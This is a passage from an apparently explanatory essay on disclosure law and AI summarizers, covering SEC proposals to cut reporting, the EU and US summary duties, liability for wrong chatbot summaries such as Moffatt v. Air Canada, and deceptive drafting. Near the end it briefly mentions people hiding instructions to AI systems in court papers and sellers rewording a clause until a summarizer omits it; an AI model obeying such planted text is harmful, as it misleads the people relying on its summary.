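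On November 13, the SEC (2026) proposed a broader rewrite of the rules on pay. Most companies would report the pay of two executives instead of five or more. They would have to disclose an executive's perks, such as personal use of a company jet, only if the perks totaled at least $150,000 a year, up from $10,000. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) calls the proposal potentially the most comprehensive revision of these rules since 2006.

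These are still proposals, though the comment periods on the May plans have closed. In *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*, Cahill expects the remaining commissioners to adopt them promptly despite any opposition. By August 8, the SEC had received more than 170,000 original letters about twice-yearly reporting, and 99.5 percent opposed it, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The commission was designed for five members but has had only two since October, according to Behar (2026) in *A one-person quorum*.

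Bradford Levy, who teaches the class on rearranging disclosures, told Bloomberg Government in May that AI makes the push against long documents increasingly irrelevant. Behar, who runs the shareholder group As You Sow, said in the same article that the SEC was trying to suppress information when investors could finally handle more of it.

SEC officials replied that companies also have to verify every statement and stand behind it, and that this burden discourages them from going public. If they stay private, investors' tools will have no filings to read. This is a fair point, since tools that help investors read filings don't lower companies' costs of verifying them.

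Levy's point also needs a qualification, because length affects machines too, as Liu and Liu showed with padded filings. Many professionals also don't rely on machines. *How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures* (Dunshee, 2026) reports a survey of 100 large institutional investors, in which 41 percent used AI always or often to analyse company filings and 27 percent did so rarely or never.

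The effect of shortening a disclosure depends on what is removed. Investors would lose nothing if annual reports dropped the passages they repeat verbatim. But suppose a chief executive's only perk is $140,000 of personal flights. The company has to report the flights today. Under the November proposal, it could omit them, and a summarizer couldn't recover them from the filing.

Cutting documents can make disclosure harder to read. In September, the SEC proposed ending the requirement to send shareholders a separate annual report, because the financial information is already in the 10-K. That would leave shareholders with only the longer document, and Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* notes that the annual report is usually easier to read than the 10-K.

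### Duties to summarize

Some laws require a summary alongside the full document. Article 14(5) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to summarize their terms, including the remedies available to users. The summary must be concise, easily accessible, machine-readable, and written in clear and unambiguous language. Article 12 of the GDPR covers far more companies, but it requires only clear writing, not a separate summary.

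The platform writes its own summary, and Article 14(5) specifically requires only that the summary include remedies. A platform could therefore summarize its terms accurately but omit the one that would put users off. Dagogo-Jack and Samples found that people trust a company more when it offers a summary, which makes such an omission more harmful. A stricter rule could require the summary to state every term that takes away a right granted elsewhere in the document. In a summary of the alarm contract, clause 88 would then appear next to the refund.

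A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Terms-of-service Labeling, Design, and Readability Act* (2025), or TLDR Act, would create a similar duty for American websites and apps. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, companies other than small businesses would have to put a summary table resembling a nutrition label at the top of their terms, show in a graphic how they share data with third parties, and mark up the full text with XML tags that software can read.

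The tags could matter more than the table. If the rules required a fixed tag for "limits on refunds", any summarizer could find clause 88 without having to work out that "rights under clause 12" means the refund. A seller can now hide a truthful clause under a dull heading without breaking a specific rule, but leaving off a required tag would be a violation that a regulator could check for with simple software.

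The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Senators Cassidy and Luján introduced it on March 10, 2025, and the tracker wtfvote.us lists no action since its referral to the Commerce Committee. Earlier versions, introduced in both chambers in January 2022, failed, and this one will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Who pays for a wrong summary?

Courts have long been willing to hold a company responsible for misdescribing its own terms. In the English case *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning and Dyeing Co* (1951), a customer leaving a wedding dress to be cleaned asked why she had to sign a receipt. The shop assistant said it excluded liability for damage to the beads and sequins, but it actually excluded liability for any damage. The dress came back stained, and the Court of Appeal refused to let the cleaners rely on the clause, even though the customer had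 signed the receipt. She did not have to prove that the assistant meant to deceive her.

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result for a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told a traveller that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, but a page linked in its answer said he could not. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that the traveller could have checked the page. The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

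Neither case helps the alarm buyer whose own assistant left out clause 88. The seller didn't write that summary, and if sellers were bound by whatever a customer's chatbot wrote, they would have a different contract with each customer. The assistant's provider produced the summary, but its terms of service usually leave the risk with the user.

The argument for making the provider pay is that it can test its summarizer on thousands of contracts, while each user sees only a few. Suppose one summary in 1,000 costs a user $900. Full liability would then cost the provider an average of 90 cents per summary. A check that prevented a third of these losses would save the provider 30 cents per summary. The cheaper check by Fox and colleagues cost about five cents per medical note. Without liability, the provider would pay for the check and save nothing.

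But an extra 90 cents per summary could also lead a free service to stop summarizing contracts, and most of its users would go back to reading nothing. Or the service might protect itself by adding a warning about every clause, which would bring back the overload. A negligence rule would be a reasonable compromise. The provider would pay only if it had skipped sensible checks, and the user would bear the loss from an honest mistake. For that to work, courts or legislators would have to override the terms most providers use to exclude negligence claims.

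Europe's new product liability directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data. A missed refund is a purely financial loss, so the buyer would have to rely on other law.

### Does a summarizer strengthen the duty to read?

American courts already bind people to most contract terms they could have read, so AI matters mainly for the exceptions. For example, courts can refuse to enforce a harsh term that surprised the customer. A seller could argue that no term is a surprise when a free AI assistant would have explained it in seconds.

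There is some logic to this, since the duty to read seems unfair partly because reading takes so long, and asking an assistant one question takes almost no time. The law professor Stacy-Ann Elvy explains in her Jotwell review that Arbel and Becher think smart readers may make the no-reading problem obsolete as a reason for protecting consumers. They accept that other reasons, such as a lack of competition, would remain. They also worry that courts could rely too heavily on consumers' access to these tools, and that companies could save their worst terms for people who don't use them.

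The objection is strongest when the summarizer is wrong. Suppose the alarm buyer did ask an assistant for a summary, and it missed clause 88. If a court ruled that access to the assistant made the clause fair, the buyer would lose the refund. If the assistant provider's terms were also enforceable, the buyer couldn't recover the money from the provider. The buyer, who was least able to find the mistake, would bear the entire loss, and the seller would profit. Someone without an assistant would also lose, because the court would hold them to a standard they had no way to meet.

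Courts could avoid this by looking at what the assistants' summaries would have included. A seller that wanted to rely on the assistants would have to show that, at the time of the sale, the popular ones included the clause when given an ordinary request for a summary. Sellers can readily produce this evidence by testing a contract before publishing it. If the summaries left out the clause, the same test would help the buyer show that the clause was a surprise. The drawback is cost. Providers update their models, so someone would have to save the results in advance, and few people would hire an expert to argue over a $900 alarm.

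*Moffatt* suggests that the law also should not require people to check an assistant's summary against the contract. The tribunal saw no reason why the traveller should have had to check one part of the airline's website against another. A duty to check the summary would be just as unrealistic, since it would amount to the old duty to read.

### When is drafting for machines deceptive?

Courts have punished people for hiding instructions to AI systems in court papers. Visible wording that a model tends to skip is a harder case, but a company can deceive people without making a false statement. In 2009, the US Federal Trade Commission charged a Sears company with deception over software that tracked nearly everything its users did online. Sears had disclosed the tracking, but revealed its full extent only in a lengthy licence agreement. The case settled, so no court ruled on whether this was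 deceptive. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding important information, or providing it unclearly, as a misleading omission.

Investors have a comparable argument. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate a central part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, but that a half-truth can. Some lower courts also apply a "buried facts" doctrine, under which a disclosure can be inadequate if it scatters the relevant facts so widely that a reasonable shareholder wouldn't connect them (*Werner v. Werner*, 2001). Clauses 12 and 88 would fit that description well if they were in a document for shareholders.

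All of these rules depend on what a reasonable person would understand. The case for extending them to machine readers is that a summarizer is another way for the seller's words to reach the customer. If most customers rely on one, a seller that tries different wordings until the summarizer omits clause 88 decides what they learn, much as Sears did by choosing where to put the tracking clause.

The case against this liability is that the seller doesn't control the summarizer. A model update could make a contract misleading even though nobody had changed the text. Companies might start writing for whichever model was most popular, and providers would have less reason to fix their own mistakes. Requiring proof that the company meant to mislead would protect honest drafters, but that proof is hard to get. A safe harbour might work better. It would protect a company from such claims if it placed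 every exception beside the right it limits, however a model summarized the text.

Better summarizers could also weaken the existing protection. A company accused of burying a fact could borrow Wesley Gray's remark that everyone now has a supercomputer, and argue that nothing in a public filing is buried. Liu and Liu's experiments are a good answer to that defence, because a model that can find a risk when asked may still give it almost no weight in its advice. A court that tested only whether a model could find the fact would clear the company, even if investors who asked the model for a general opinion had no warning.
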